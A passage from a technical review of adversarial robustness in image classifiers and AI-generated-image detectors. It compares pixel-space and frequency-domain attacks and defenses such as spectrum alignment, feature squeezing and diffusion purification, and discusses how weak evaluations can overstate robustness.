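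SHIELD failed a year later. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), a group that included several of SHIELD's developers, attacked it with full knowledge of the compression and the models. SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen for 643, although training the voting models separately from scratch made these targeted errors considerably less frequent. The test allowed changes of up to 16 gray levels and used PGD, which the original evaluation had not included, so the failure isn't due to the attacker's knowledge alone.

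The finding about low frequencies now has a defensive use. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a perturbation that people can add to their own photographs to stop others from training a deepfake generator on them. Social media sites compress uploaded pictures, which would weaken ordinary high-frequency perturbations. This perturbation has its energy at low and middle frequencies, and its structure survives JPEG compression at quality 75 and even 50.

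### A theorem about two kinds of perturbation

A filter's failure might not generalize to other defenses. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved a broader result in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showing that in one simple setting no classifier can withstand two kinds of perturbation at once.

In this setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features. The feature x₀ is a strong clue that equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The features x₁ to x_d are weak clues, each an independent normal variable with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. When d is large, a single weak clue reveals almost nothing about y, but the sum of the weak clues can be informative.

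One attacker may make a spread-out change of up to 2η to every feature (a p = ∞ limit). Another may make a concentrated change, in which the absolute changes to all features add up to at most 2 (a p = 1 limit). When d is large, the spread-out change barely affects x₀ but can reverse all the weak clues by moving their means from yη to −yη. The concentrated change can reverse x₀ but barely changes the sum of the weak clues. A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore withstands the spread-out change and fails under the concentrated one, while a classifier that adds up the weak clues does the opposite.

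The theorem states that no classifier does better by combining them. Every classifier's error rates against the two attackers average at least one half, and always answering +1 achieves an average of exactly one half.

Applying the spread-out change to an input with label +1 leaves the strong clue distributed as for +1 but makes the weak clues distributed as for −1. Using the concentrated change to reverse the strong clue of an input with label −1 produces exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies against these two changes add up to exactly 1. The worst changes within the limits are at least as harmful, so average accuracy across the two kinds of change cannot exceed one half.

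The argument requires that each attacker can completely reverse one group of features, and that no other features exist. It does not depend on what the attacker knows about the classifier or how the classifier was trained. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for spread-out noise combined with small rotations and shifts of a picture. There the average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions the strong clue can move to grows.

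The theorem only partly supports the domain view. Both limits apply to the same features, so if those features are pixels, both attacks are pixel-space attacks. A defense against one can therefore fail against the other even within the same domain. The claim that a defense "works against pixel changes" is too broad unless it specifies the norm and the limit.

Tramèr and Boneh then looked for the trade-off in real networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained one model against each of three pixel limits. Each model did fairly well against its own attack, with accuracies of 91.1% for p = ∞, 78.5% for p = 1 and 71.8% for p = 2. But the model trained for p = ∞ was only 12.1% and 11.3% accurate against the other two. A single model trained against all three was 49.9% or 52.4% accurate, depending on the method, when the attacker could choose the worst attack for each image.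 Without a trade-off, its accuracy could have been as high as 71.8%.

The training method caused part of this failure. The jointly trained models learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which leaves a gradient attack with no gradient to follow. During training the models seemed to withstand the p = 1 and p = 2 attacks, but attacks that do not use gradients defeated them. The trade-off was much milder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A model trained against both p = ∞ and p = 1 reached 61.1% against the worse of the two attacks, compared with a ceiling of 66.2%.

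### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a larger experiment on full-size photographs in 100 classes. They used 32 attacks, made up of five types at several strengths each. Three types changed pixels under limits with p = ∞, 2 and 1. A fourth, elastic deformation, warped the picture. The fifth changed the coefficients of JPEG's cosine transform, with a limit on the largest change to any coefficient, so it counts as a frequency-domain attack here. Kang and colleagues trained models against attacks of each type and tested them on all 32.

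Training against strong elastic deformation made models more robust to it and less robust to everything else. This fits the domain view and goes further, since that view predicts only that a defense won't help outside its own domain, not that it will do harm there. However, compared with training under the p = ∞ pixel limit, training under the p = 2 limit gave slightly lower accuracy against p = ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the other types, including the frequency-domain attack. So the choice of norm within the pixel domain affected protection in the frequency domain.

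Guo and colleagues note that the cosine transform, suitably scaled, preserves Euclidean length. A change of Euclidean (p = 2) size ε in pixels has the same size in frequencies, so the set of allowed changes is identical in both domains. A defense that covers the whole set in one domain therefore covers it in the other. Pixel-space and frequency-domain limits differ only for other norms, such as p = ∞, where a small change to every pixel can add up to a large change in one coefficient. JPEG's transform rescales and reduces the color information, so the equality does not apply exactly to Kang and colleagues' attack.

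They also warn that the choice of attack strengths can create or hide a failure to transfer. If an experimenter tests one type of attack only at high strengths and another only at low ones, the first will look harder to resist. They recommend testing each type across a range of strengths, from attacks so weak that training on them hardly affects ordinary accuracy to attacks that cause serious errors. Comparing one pixel attack with one frequency attack, each at a single strength, therefore gives weak evidence about either domain.

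### What newer defenses achieve

Work since 2025 has improved on these results, but the trade-off remains. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The models' robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across several norms, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case, than against p = ∞ attacks alone. The p = 1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained for p = ∞, as Tramèr and Boneh had found on CIFAR-10.

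Some researchers now give each kind of attack its own part of the network. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a classifier with several specialized sets of weights, or experts, and a router that chooses among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, it correctly classified 18.23% of images under all three attacks (p = 1, 2 and ∞), compared with 15.86% for the best earlier method they tested. On 100 classes of larger photographs, it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52%. Without an attack, its accuracy was 58.34% on CIFAR-100 and 73.58% on the larger photographs.

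Combining defenses that each work in their own domain does not guarantee one that works in both, because the router gives an attacker a new target. Zhang and Wang tested a p = ∞ attack that steers an image toward the expert for p = 1 and makes that expert fail. With their standard settings, accuracy on the larger photographs was 38.18% under this attack. When they admitted more narrowly specialized experts, accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under the ordinary p = ∞ attack but fell to 15.67% under the steering attack.

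Xie and colleagues tried to separate attacks by their spectra. Pixel noise has most of its energy at high frequencies and color changes at low ones, so their system, TaFD, identifies the likely type of attack and processes the image with frequency masks for that type. They trained TaFD and several other defenses on CIFAR-100 against pixel and color attacks together. RAMP reached 25.5% accuracy against a p = ∞ pixel attack but only 2.9% against a color attack. MNG had the reverse problem, with 4.7% and 30.3%. TaFD reached 13.6% and 37.4%, a better balance but still well below RAMP on the pixel attack. The frequency masks contributed little to this balance. Without them, TaFD's accuracy was slightly higher under the p = ∞ attack, at 15.1%, although it fell from 33.8% to 23.6% under the p = 2 attack.

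In other results, robustness carries over more between kinds of attack, though often in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks, some with limits on pixel changes and others "semantic", such as natural-looking corruption. Training on pixel attacks improved robustness to most semantic ones, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to pixel changes. If the same holds for forensic detectors, a defense built for pixel changes would be more likely to protect against other kinds of attack than a defense built for another kind of change.

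*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the clearest exception to the domain view, a defense that gained protection against a kind of attack it was not trained on. A classifier trained only against p = ∞ attacks scored 51.44% against them and 14.87% against spatial attacks, which warp the picture. Training on both kinds, with the harder one chosen for each image, produced the usual trade-off, with scores of 44.96% and 53.68%. But adding a regularization term to the p = ∞ training, without any warped pictures, raised accuracy under spatial attacks to 34.78% and left accuracy under p = ∞ attacks almost unchanged at 51.49%. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by less than three points.

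*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews several approaches to defending one model against diverse attacks and describes the gains from all of them as limited. These experiments concern object classifiers, which rely on evidence that is easier to preserve than a forensic trace.

### How much a proof in a simple setting can show

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem does not prove that real detectors must face the trade-off, because it assumes that data consists of a strong clue and a set of independent normal variables, and real images do not. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They only hypothesize that current models rely on superficial statistics with similar properties.

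The theorem holds because the setting contains no feature that withstands both attackers. If we add a feature that always equals 10y, neither attacker can reverse it when d is large, since one can move it by only 2η and the other by at most 2. A classifier that uses this feature alone is then always right. Whether a real detector can resist both kinds of perturbation depends on whether some traces survive both and whether training finds them. The small gap on CIFAR-10 and the effect of regularization suggest that object classifiers have some such features. The forensic detector that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained on attacked video still caught most fakes under attack, so at least some forensic traces are more robust.

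A similar objection applies to the filter condition, because real detectors are not linear. A neural network's score is often close to linear for small changes, with the gradient in place of w, but training behind the filter can change that gradient and make the detector rely on traces that survive. The argument about erasing the trace does not require linearity. It applies to every detector behind the filter, however well trained, if the part of the trace inside the pass band is no larger than ε at any pixel. Whether it is that small depends on the generator and on the cutoff the defender chooses.

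## The view that pixel and frequency attacks exploit the same weakness

The Fourier transform is invertible, so an attacker can produce the same altered image by changing either pixels or frequency coefficients. On the opposing view, both kinds of attack exploit a detector's reliance on fragile high-frequency traces. If so, a spectral defense that reduces this reliance should also help against pixel changes.

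### The same change measured in pixels and in frequencies

Parseval's theorem relates the two ways of measuring a change. If δ is a change to an image of M by N pixels and D(u,v) are its Fourier coefficients, then

Σ |δ(x,y)|² = (1/MN) · Σ |D(u,v)|².

The left side is the energy of the change. Because of the theorem, a p = 2 limit allows the same changes in both domains. The theorem does not determine the size of the largest single change (p = ∞), which most pixel limits restrict.

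Suppose a wave with an amplitude of one gray level, 1/255, is added to a 256 by 256 grayscale image with values from 0 to 1. For almost any frequency, all of the wave's energy goes into two coefficients, at (u,v) and (−u,−v), each with a magnitude of ½ × 65,536 × 1/255, or about 128.5. The table compares this wave with two other changes.

| Change to the image | Largest change to a pixel | Size of the coefficients that change | Energy |
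|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with an amplitude of one gray level | 0.004 | 128.5 (two coefficients) | 0.50 |
| Random noise of plus or minus one gray level | 0.004 | About 1 (all coefficients) | 1.01 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 (all coefficients) | 1.00 |

If each coefficient could change by at most 1, an attacker could turn a pixel from black to white but would have to keep the wave below a hundredth of a gray level. With a limit of one gray level per pixel instead, the attacker could add the wave but could not turn the pixel white. A detector that relies on a few coefficients can therefore react strongly to a pixel change that nobody can see.

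The choice of limit also affects how robust a model appears. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) attacked leading robust classifiers of small photographs while limiting the change to each Fourier coefficient. They scaled the transform to preserve energy, so a limit of ε per coefficient allows the same total energy as a limit of ε per pixel. At 20/255 per coefficient, all the classifiers had almost zero accuracy, including those trained against pixel attacks. That limit allows about six times the energy of the usual 8/255 pixel limit, so the attack was also larger. But classifiers trained only on ordinary corruptions withstood coefficient changes about as well as those trained on pixel attacks, which suggests that pixel training gave little extra protection against such changes.

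The two kinds of attack also use closely related gradients. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used only the chain rule to prove that when the transform preserves energy, the Fourier transform of a model's pixel gradient is its gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients. A step along the gradient therefore gives the same image in either domain. Attacks with a p = ∞ limit, however, give different images in the two domains because they keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

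The theorem lets researchers measure how sensitive a model is to each frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers of small photographs were most sensitive to high frequencies, that classifiers of house numbers were most sensitive to low ones, and that PGD perturbations had matching spectra. When they trained models to be sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, the PGD perturbations shifted to middle frequencies too. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues had also concluded, in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset.

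These findings support the idea of a shared weakness, since a pixel attack exploits whatever frequencies the model depends on. They also suggest that a defense based on this idea is limited if it only moves the model's sensitivity from one frequency band to another, because an attacker who can compute the new gradient will target the new band.

Protection against one perturbation does not always carry over to another with the same spectrum, either. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as a fog effect. The classifier became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most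 of their energy at low frequencies. Results for high-frequency corruptions were more consistent. A classifier trained behind a low-pass filter did better than an ordinary one on speckle noise (75.0% against 70.4%) and worse in fog (81.9% against 90.0%).

### The frequency-bias hypothesis

In November 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed that forensic detectors share a weakness of this kind, which they call frequency bias. They hypothesize that a detector overfits the mostly high-frequency gap between the spectra of the real and fake images it was trained on. A different generator leaves a different gap, and a perturbation alters the gap, so the detector fails in both cases. If they are right, the same bias causes poor generalization to new generators and poor robustness to attacks.

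Liu and colleagues' measurements of attacked images fit the hypothesis. The average distance between the spectra of real faces and of faces from ProGAN, a GAN published in 2017, was 4.44%. Attacking the fakes with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step relative of PGD, at 8/255 raised the distance to 12.22%, which made their spectra less like those of real faces. Yet a ResNet18 detector classified every attacked fake as real. They used a ResNet to compute the attack, so it would be expected to fool a ResNet, but Xception, a detector with a different design, also missed 82% of the attacked fakes. The detectors had apparently learned one particular pattern and did not respond to unusual spectra in general.

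Liu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in two ways. First, they removed the high frequencies from all images, trained four detectors on real faces and ProGAN fakes, and tested them on images filtered the same way. The test fakes came from ProGAN and from StyleGAN, a later GAN, and some of the ProGAN fakes had compression, noise or FGSM perturbations. As more of the high frequencies were removed, accuracy on ordinary ProGAN fakes fell, while accuracy on StyleGAN fakes and perturbed fakes rose markedly for ResNet18 and Xception. They report no such gain for the other two detectors, DenseNet and EfficientNet.

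This is moderate evidence. Half of the detectors behaved as the hypothesis predicts, and the improvement on StyleGAN can't be due to the filter removing an attack, because those images had not been attacked. For the FGSM images, however, the filter also removed part of the perturbation, and the experiment does not separate this effect from a change in what the detector had learned.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues trained a small detector on unperturbed ProGAN images and tested it after each pass through the training data. Accuracy on StyleGAN fakes and perturbed fakes rose until about the sixth pass, then fell considerably. They attribute this to the "frequency principle", which holds that neural networks learn low frequencies before high ones. The result is consistent with that explanation, but any kind of overfitting could produce the same rise and fall. The original principle also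 concerns how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how fine the detail in an image is.

Broader tests give this view mixed support. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) mapped which frequencies different detectors are sensitive to. CNNSpot, DenseNet and Swin had similar maps, and a perturbation computed on CNNSpot fooled the other two in 98.0% and 94.8% of cases. ViT shared fewer sensitive frequencies with CNNSpot, and the same attack fooled it in 51.5% of cases. Pixel attacks also worked against detectors built on frequency features. Averaged over two such detectors and four test settings, transferred PGD perturbations succeeded in about 42% of cases, compared with about 32% for an attack that varies the spectrum while searching for a perturbation. Both attacks had the same pixel limit, 8/255.

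One of their results is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. FreqMask, another detector, was trained with parts of the spectrum hidden, which should make it less dependent on any one set of frequencies. PGD perturbations computed on CNNSpot still fooled it in 77.2% of cases, and the strongest attack Diao and colleagues tried did so in 98.4%. Masking frequencies in training therefore does not reliably protect against pixel changes, even when the attacker never uses the target detector.

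In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) studied images from newer generators, including Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which often have sharp peaks at regular intervals in their spectra. They removed the peaks and ran several published detectors on the altered images. One detector, from 2023, flagged about half as many fakes as before on average, although it was almost unaffected for three of the generators. Most of the other detectors changed little. Mandelli and colleagues suggest that training on compressed images had taught detectors to ignore peaks, since JPEG compression creates a regular pattern of its own.

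This counts against the idea that detectors depend on the most visible spectral artifact. It does not refute frequency bias, because removing the peaks leaves most of the high-frequency spectrum in place. Detectors are often designed to rely on that part of the spectrum. *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a group of detectors that use small networks because they pick up high-frequency patterns well.

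### How spectrum alignment works

Spectrum alignment, which Liu and colleagues based on the frequency-bias hypothesis, begins by rescaling the spectrum of a fake. They average the amplitudes around circles of radius r, which turns each spectrum into a curve from low to high frequencies. They find the 50 real images and the 50 fakes that look most like the fake in question, since pictures with different content have different spectra, and fit a power law a·r^b to each group. With a₊ and b₊ for the real images and a₋ and b₋ for the fakes, the ratio of the two fitted curves is

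R(r) = (a₊/a₋) · r^(b₊ − b₋).

Frequencies run from 0 to 1, and the process leaves those below a threshold of 0.2 alone. Above it, each amplitude of the fake is multiplied by

1 + (R(r) − 1) · S(r), where S(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − 0.2))).

The phases stay the same. The weight S(r) is meant to make the correction gradual, but on this scale it only runs from 0.50 to 0.69, so the formula never makes the full correction. Suppose the fake has twice the correct amplitude at r = 0.5. Then R is 0.5 and S is about 0.57, so the amplitude falls to 71% of its original value instead of 50%.

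An autoencoder then reduces the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues train it by randomly distorting the high frequencies of real photographs, using a similar formula, and having it restore the originals. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would mostly measure low frequencies, so they score low and high frequencies separately. For low frequencies, they compare features computed by an image classifier, which track how similar two pictures look. For high frequencies, they compare the Fourier coefficients directly and give larger errors more weight. The trained network then processes a rescaled fake as if it were restoring a distorted photograph.

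Rescaling alone reduced the average spectral distance between ProGAN fakes and real faces from 4.44% to 1.08%, the autoencoder alone reduced it to 0.62%, and the two together reduced it to 0.22%. Low-pass filters increased it to between 4.92% and 8.17% because they also remove high-frequency energy that photographs normally have. Low-pass filtering and spectrum alignment therefore have nearly opposite effects on a fake's spectrum, although both are spectral defenses.

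Other papers use related ideas for different purposes. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) matches fake training images to real ones in both pixels and high frequencies, so that a detector can't learn irrelevant differences such as file format. In audio, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) trains a detector on high-frequency perturbations to make it rely less on fragile cues.

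### Results against a pixel attack

Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the defense. The first aligns about half of the training images but does not align images when the detector is in use. The second aligns images both in training and in use. The third, a hybrid, also adds differences between original and aligned fakes to the training images, which makes those images harder to classify. For comparison, they trained a detector on compressed and noisy images, a common form of data augmentation.

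The table gives the percentage of fakes that ResNet18 classified correctly after Liu and colleagues trained it on ProGAN fakes. The test images are altered ProGAN fakes, except in the StyleGAN column. TR-Net, an attack from *Making DeepFakes more spurious* (2022), removes several kinds of generation trace at once and does not depend on the detector being attacked.

| Defense | StyleGAN fakes | Compression | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | TR-Net |
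|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.31 | 45.85 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 19.77 |
| Compression-and-noise augmentation | 59.21 | 90.11 | 49.88 | 49.91 | 31.69 |
| Alignment in training only | 61.41 | 74.70 | 65.39 | 60.93 | 58.97 |
| Alignment in training and in use | 81.13 | 87.27 | 85.04 | 84.99 | 79.59 |
| Hybrid | 83.20 | 90.89 | 81.89 | 85.64 | 80.80 |

The augmented detector did very well on compression, which it had seen in training, but poorly on TR-Net, which it had not. That fits the view that a defense protects only its own domain. Alignment fits the shared-weakness view better. Liu and colleagues designed alignment around spectra and did not train the detector on FGSM images, yet alignment raised accuracy against this pixel attack from 0% to 84.99%. Accuracy on StyleGAN fakes also rose, as one would expect if generalization and robustness have a common cause. Results for Xception were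 similar, as its accuracy at 8/255 was 18.34% without a defense and 82.97% with alignment in both training and use.

In the first version, only the training images are aligned, so nothing cleans the attacked image before it reaches the detector. Accuracy at 8/255 was still 60.93%, so training must have changed what the detector relies on, or at least changed it enough that the old perturbation no longer worked. Ordinary augmentation without alignment reached 49.91%, so aligning the training images added about 11 percentage points. The second version, which also aligns images before they reach the detector, added another 24 points, some of which may come from the autoencoder removing the perturbation.

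Liu and colleagues computed the FGSM perturbations on an undefended ResNet, so the defended detectors faced a transferred attack. It was also a weak attack, since FGSM takes only one step. The result shows that a spectral defense can stop a pixel-space change designed for a different model, but not that it would stop every pixel change within 8/255.

The accuracies also cover only fakes, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many real photographs each defended detector wrongly flags. A detector that flagged 85% of real and fake images alike would score 85% in this table without being able to tell them apart. The 49.91% for ordinary augmentation is no better than a coin toss.

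This omission matters more for this defense than for most. Liu and colleagues note that the rescaling step cannot be applied directly to real images, because they are its reference. But a detector in use receives images that are not labeled as real or fake. In the formula for the hybrid version, only the fake training images are aligned, and the real ones are left unchanged. If only fakes pass through the autoencoder, a detector could learn to recognize the autoencoder instead of the original forgery. This is a realistic concern, since Mandelli and colleagues point out that real photographs passed through a generator's autoencoder acquire traces similar to those of generated images. A fair test would treat every image the same way, without using its label.

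The fakes were also a narrow sample. All were 128-by-128-pixel faces from two GANs trained on the same photo collection that supplied the real images. Diffusion models leave different high-frequency traces, and many current detectors rely on broader features of a picture. It is still unclear whether alignment would help such detectors against a pixel attack or remove evidence they need.

### What a white-box test would add

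In a white-box test, the attacker would compute the perturbation through the whole defended system, including the rescaling, the autoencoder and the retrained detector. Liu and colleagues call one of their tests white-box. In that test, the defended detector caught 96.41% of fakes that had gone through the same alignment process. But the attacker makes those fakes without using the detector's gradients, so the test does not measure how much a chosen pixel change can shift the detector's score.

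An earlier defense for object classifiers also used an autoencoder trained to clean attacked images, and was tested with attacks computed on the undefended classifier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) repeated that test with changes of up to two gray levels and found 75% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack, but 0% when the attack took the autoencoder into account. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that newer purification defenses also lose most of their robustness under fully adaptive white-box attacks, though adding randomness helps somewhat. Alignment differs from these defenses because the detector learns from aligned images, so it may keep more of its accuracy.

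A white-box test would also have to handle the search for 50 similar images. Gradients don't pass through that search in the usual way because it involves a discrete choice. A gradient attack might fail for this reason alone and make the defense look stronger than it is, so the test should include attacks that don't use gradients.

Restricting some of the perturbations to low frequencies would be useful. The rescaling step leaves everything below its threshold unchanged, so a perturbation there reaches the autoencoder at full strength. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise or on attacked images made classifiers more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. Under noise in that lowest band, the ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. If an aligned detector failed in the same way, alignment would have moved the weakness to lower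 frequencies without removing it.

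## The view that the attacker's knowledge matters more than the domain

According to the third account, much of what looks like an effect of the domain is due to gaps in testing, such as the lack of a white-box test of spectrum alignment. If a defense stops a pixel attack but fails against a frequency attack, the second attacker may have had better access or a better algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on four image detectors with several defenses, including their own, TRIM. PGD follows the detector's gradient. Carlini–Wagner searches for a change with a small L2 norm that makes the detector wrong with a chosen degree of confidence. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the detector's classification. Square uses only the detector's scores, trying random changes and keeping those that help. AutoAttack combines several pixel attacks, normally including FAB and Square,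 and counts as successful on an image if any of them succeeds. Zhang and colleagues describe StealthDiffusion as working on pixels and frequencies together. All the attacks except Carlini–Wagner had a perturbation limit of 8/255.

The table gives the percentage of images that CNNSpot classified correctly on the ProGAN dataset, which contains real photographs and ProGAN fakes.

| Defense | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | StealthDiffusion |
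|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.89 | 0 | 0 | 16.85 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Feature squeezing | 98.35 | 97.95 | 4.18 | 18.78 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 96.24 |
| Adversarial training on PGD | 50.63 | 49.90 | 50.58 | 50.60 | 45.39 | 44.18 | 49.86 |
| Diffusion purification | 53.37 | 53.96 | 53.96 | 53.96 | 53.95 | 53.70 | 53.89 |
| TRIM | 98.90 | 100 | 82.56 | 99.83 | 91.46 | 90.74 | 99.80 |

### Feature squeezing against two pixel attacks

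Feature squeezing runs the detector twice, once on the image and once on a blurred copy with fewer color levels. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, it treats the image as attacked. Since blurring is a low-pass filter, this is partly a spectral defense.

Squeezing kept 97.95% accuracy against PGD, 96.24% against StealthDiffusion and 0.44% against Square. The domain view would instead predict similar results for PGD and Square, since both change pixels under the same norm and limit, and it gives no reason to expect StealthDiffusion to resemble one more than the other.

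One likely reason is that the attacks stop at different points. PGD continues until the detector gives the wrong answer with very high confidence. Blurring then disrupts the perturbation, and the output moves back far enough to reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks without gradients tend to leave the detector with low confidence instead. If its output moves from 55% "real" to 45% "real" after squeezing, the classification changes, but the difference is too small for the attack to be detected. FAB also stops near the threshold, and squeezing hardly helped against it. Another possible reason is that Square changes whole blocks of pixels at once, and blocks survive blurring better than fine noise. Neither reason explains why squeezing also failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Zhang and colleagues had set to aim for high confidence.

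The detector matters as well. With UnivFD, which classifies images using features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, accuracy with squeezing against PGD was only 32.68% on the ProGAN dataset and 0.85% on GenImage, a collection with fakes from eight generators. With NPR, a detector that examines how neighboring pixels relate, the order of the two pixel attacks was reversed on GenImage, where accuracy was lower against PGD (52.14%) than against Square (73.5%).

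These results are also a problem for a simple version of the knowledge view, in which more access always makes an attack more harmful. Square had less access than PGD but did far more damage to the squeezed CNNSpot. More access helps an attacker who uses it to get around the defense, and PGD, as run here, apparently did not use it that way.

The early evidence for squeezing also came from tests against attackers who were unaware of the defense. *Feature Squeezing* reported detection rates of 98% on handwritten digits and 85% on photographs against eleven such attacks. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported 87.50% for Carlini–Wagner attacks on small photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then showed that stronger settings of existing attacks were enough to bypass the defense.

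### Signs of a weak test

An attacker with a perturbation limit can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't exceed clean accuracy. If a reported accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy, the attack was not the strongest one available.

Several of Zhang and colleagues' results fail this check. On GenImage, CNNSpot with feature squeezing was right 83.1% of the time without an attack and 100% under PGD. With TPAP, a purification method, UnivFD's accuracy rose from 71.3% without an attack to 98.74% under PGD. In these cases the perturbation made the image easier to classify, because it left a mark that the defense could recognize. An attacker who knew about the defense would have done better by submitting the original fake.

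An attack with full access can also fail for technical reasons. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested object classifiers that clean their input by compressing and rebuilding it with a neural network. One such system had 78.73% accuracy without an attack and 78.84% under white-box PGD. A transferred attack reduced it to 48.76%, which is suspicious because an attacker with less information should not do better. When the attacker replaced the compressor's gradients with those of a substitute network, accuracy fell to 0.98%. The compressor had given PGD useless gradients, a fault known as gradient masking, instead of removing the harmful changes. Some of the other compressors kept part of their accuracy under every attack tried. All the attacks changed pixels, so the domain does not explain the difference between 78.84% and 0.98%.

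### Why adversarial training collapsed

Adversarial training left CNNSpot at chance level, and two variants did no better on clean ProGAN images. Lowering the perturbation limit in training to 1/255 did not help either, with clean accuracy at 50.8%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the label, Z the features that the detector computes from a clean image, and Z̃ = Z + ΔZ the features of the attacked version. Then

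I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features and H(Y|Z) is what remains afterwards. Zhang and colleagues split the information in attacked features into two parts:

I(Z̃;Y) ≈ I(Z;Y) + I(ΔZ;Y|Z).

They tracked both parts while training one network to tell dogs from cats and another to tell real images from fakes. The second part stayed low for both networks, as it should if a network is learning to treat perturbations as noise. But in the forgery task, I(Z;Y) also stayed near zero. In learning to ignore the perturbation, the detector failed to learn what separates clean fakes from clean photographs.

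This describes the collapse more than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues estimate I(Z;Y) as H(Y) minus the loss on clean images. For two equally common labels, H(Y) is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is also the loss of a model that guesses. An estimate of zero therefore means only that the detector is guessing. They calculate I(ΔZ;Y|Z) by subtraction, so their measurements could not have contradicted the formula.

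The approximation also fails in the case that matters most, when the perturbation cancels the features. The sum on the right is exactly the information in the pair (Z, ΔZ), but the detector receives only Z + ΔZ. If ΔZ = −Z, the pair may still determine the label, but Z + ΔZ is zero and carries no information about it.

Cancellation may be part of the cause, since an attack can erase a forensic trace smaller than the attack's perturbation limit. The failure at 1/255 suggests that the training procedure was also at fault. Other procedures have worked, including the one Cakiroglu and colleagues used for video. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* reports an AUC of 94.3% to 95.5% on clean faces after several kinds of adversarial training, compared with 95.4% without it. That test was easier, however. Attacked images made up only 20% of the training data and were computed in advance, whereas standard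 adversarial training recomputes them as the detector changes. The test perturbations came from undefended detectors.

The same experiment directly compares domain and algorithm. It used PGD, FGSM and FPBA, an attack by Diao and colleagues that exploits both spatial and frequency artifacts. All three had a perturbation limit of 9/255. The attacks computed each perturbation on an undefended detector with the target's architecture. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five detectors.

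| Training included | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD images | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM images | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA images | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |

Training on PGD stopped almost all PGD attacks, but FGSM, another pixel attack and normally the weaker one, still succeeded in 31.1% of cases. That is slightly more often than FPBA, which also uses the frequency domain. The detectors seem to have learned the pattern that PGD leaves behind.

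### How a purifier erases the evidence

Diffusion purification cleans an image by adding random noise and then having a diffusion model remove it. The noisy version of an image x is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where n is random noise and a smaller a means more of it. The noise has to be strong enough to bury the attacker's perturbation. But a forensic trace may be no larger than the perturbation, in which case it disappears too. The diffusion model then fills in the lost detail with detail of its own. A real photograph comes out with generated texture, and a fake comes out with its original texture partly replaced, so the detector has little left to tell them apart.

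This is consistent with CNNSpot's nearly constant row in the table. Its accuracy was between 53.70% and 53.96% under all six attacks, whatever their domain, and 53.37% without an attack. A purifier that made the detector equally robust in every domain would also give a nearly constant row, but with much higher accuracy. The damage was less severe in some other cases, such as UnivFD on the ProGAN dataset, where clean accuracy was 62.5%. Retraining a detector on purified images might recover more accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues used purification only at test time.

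### A robust encoder under two kinds of access

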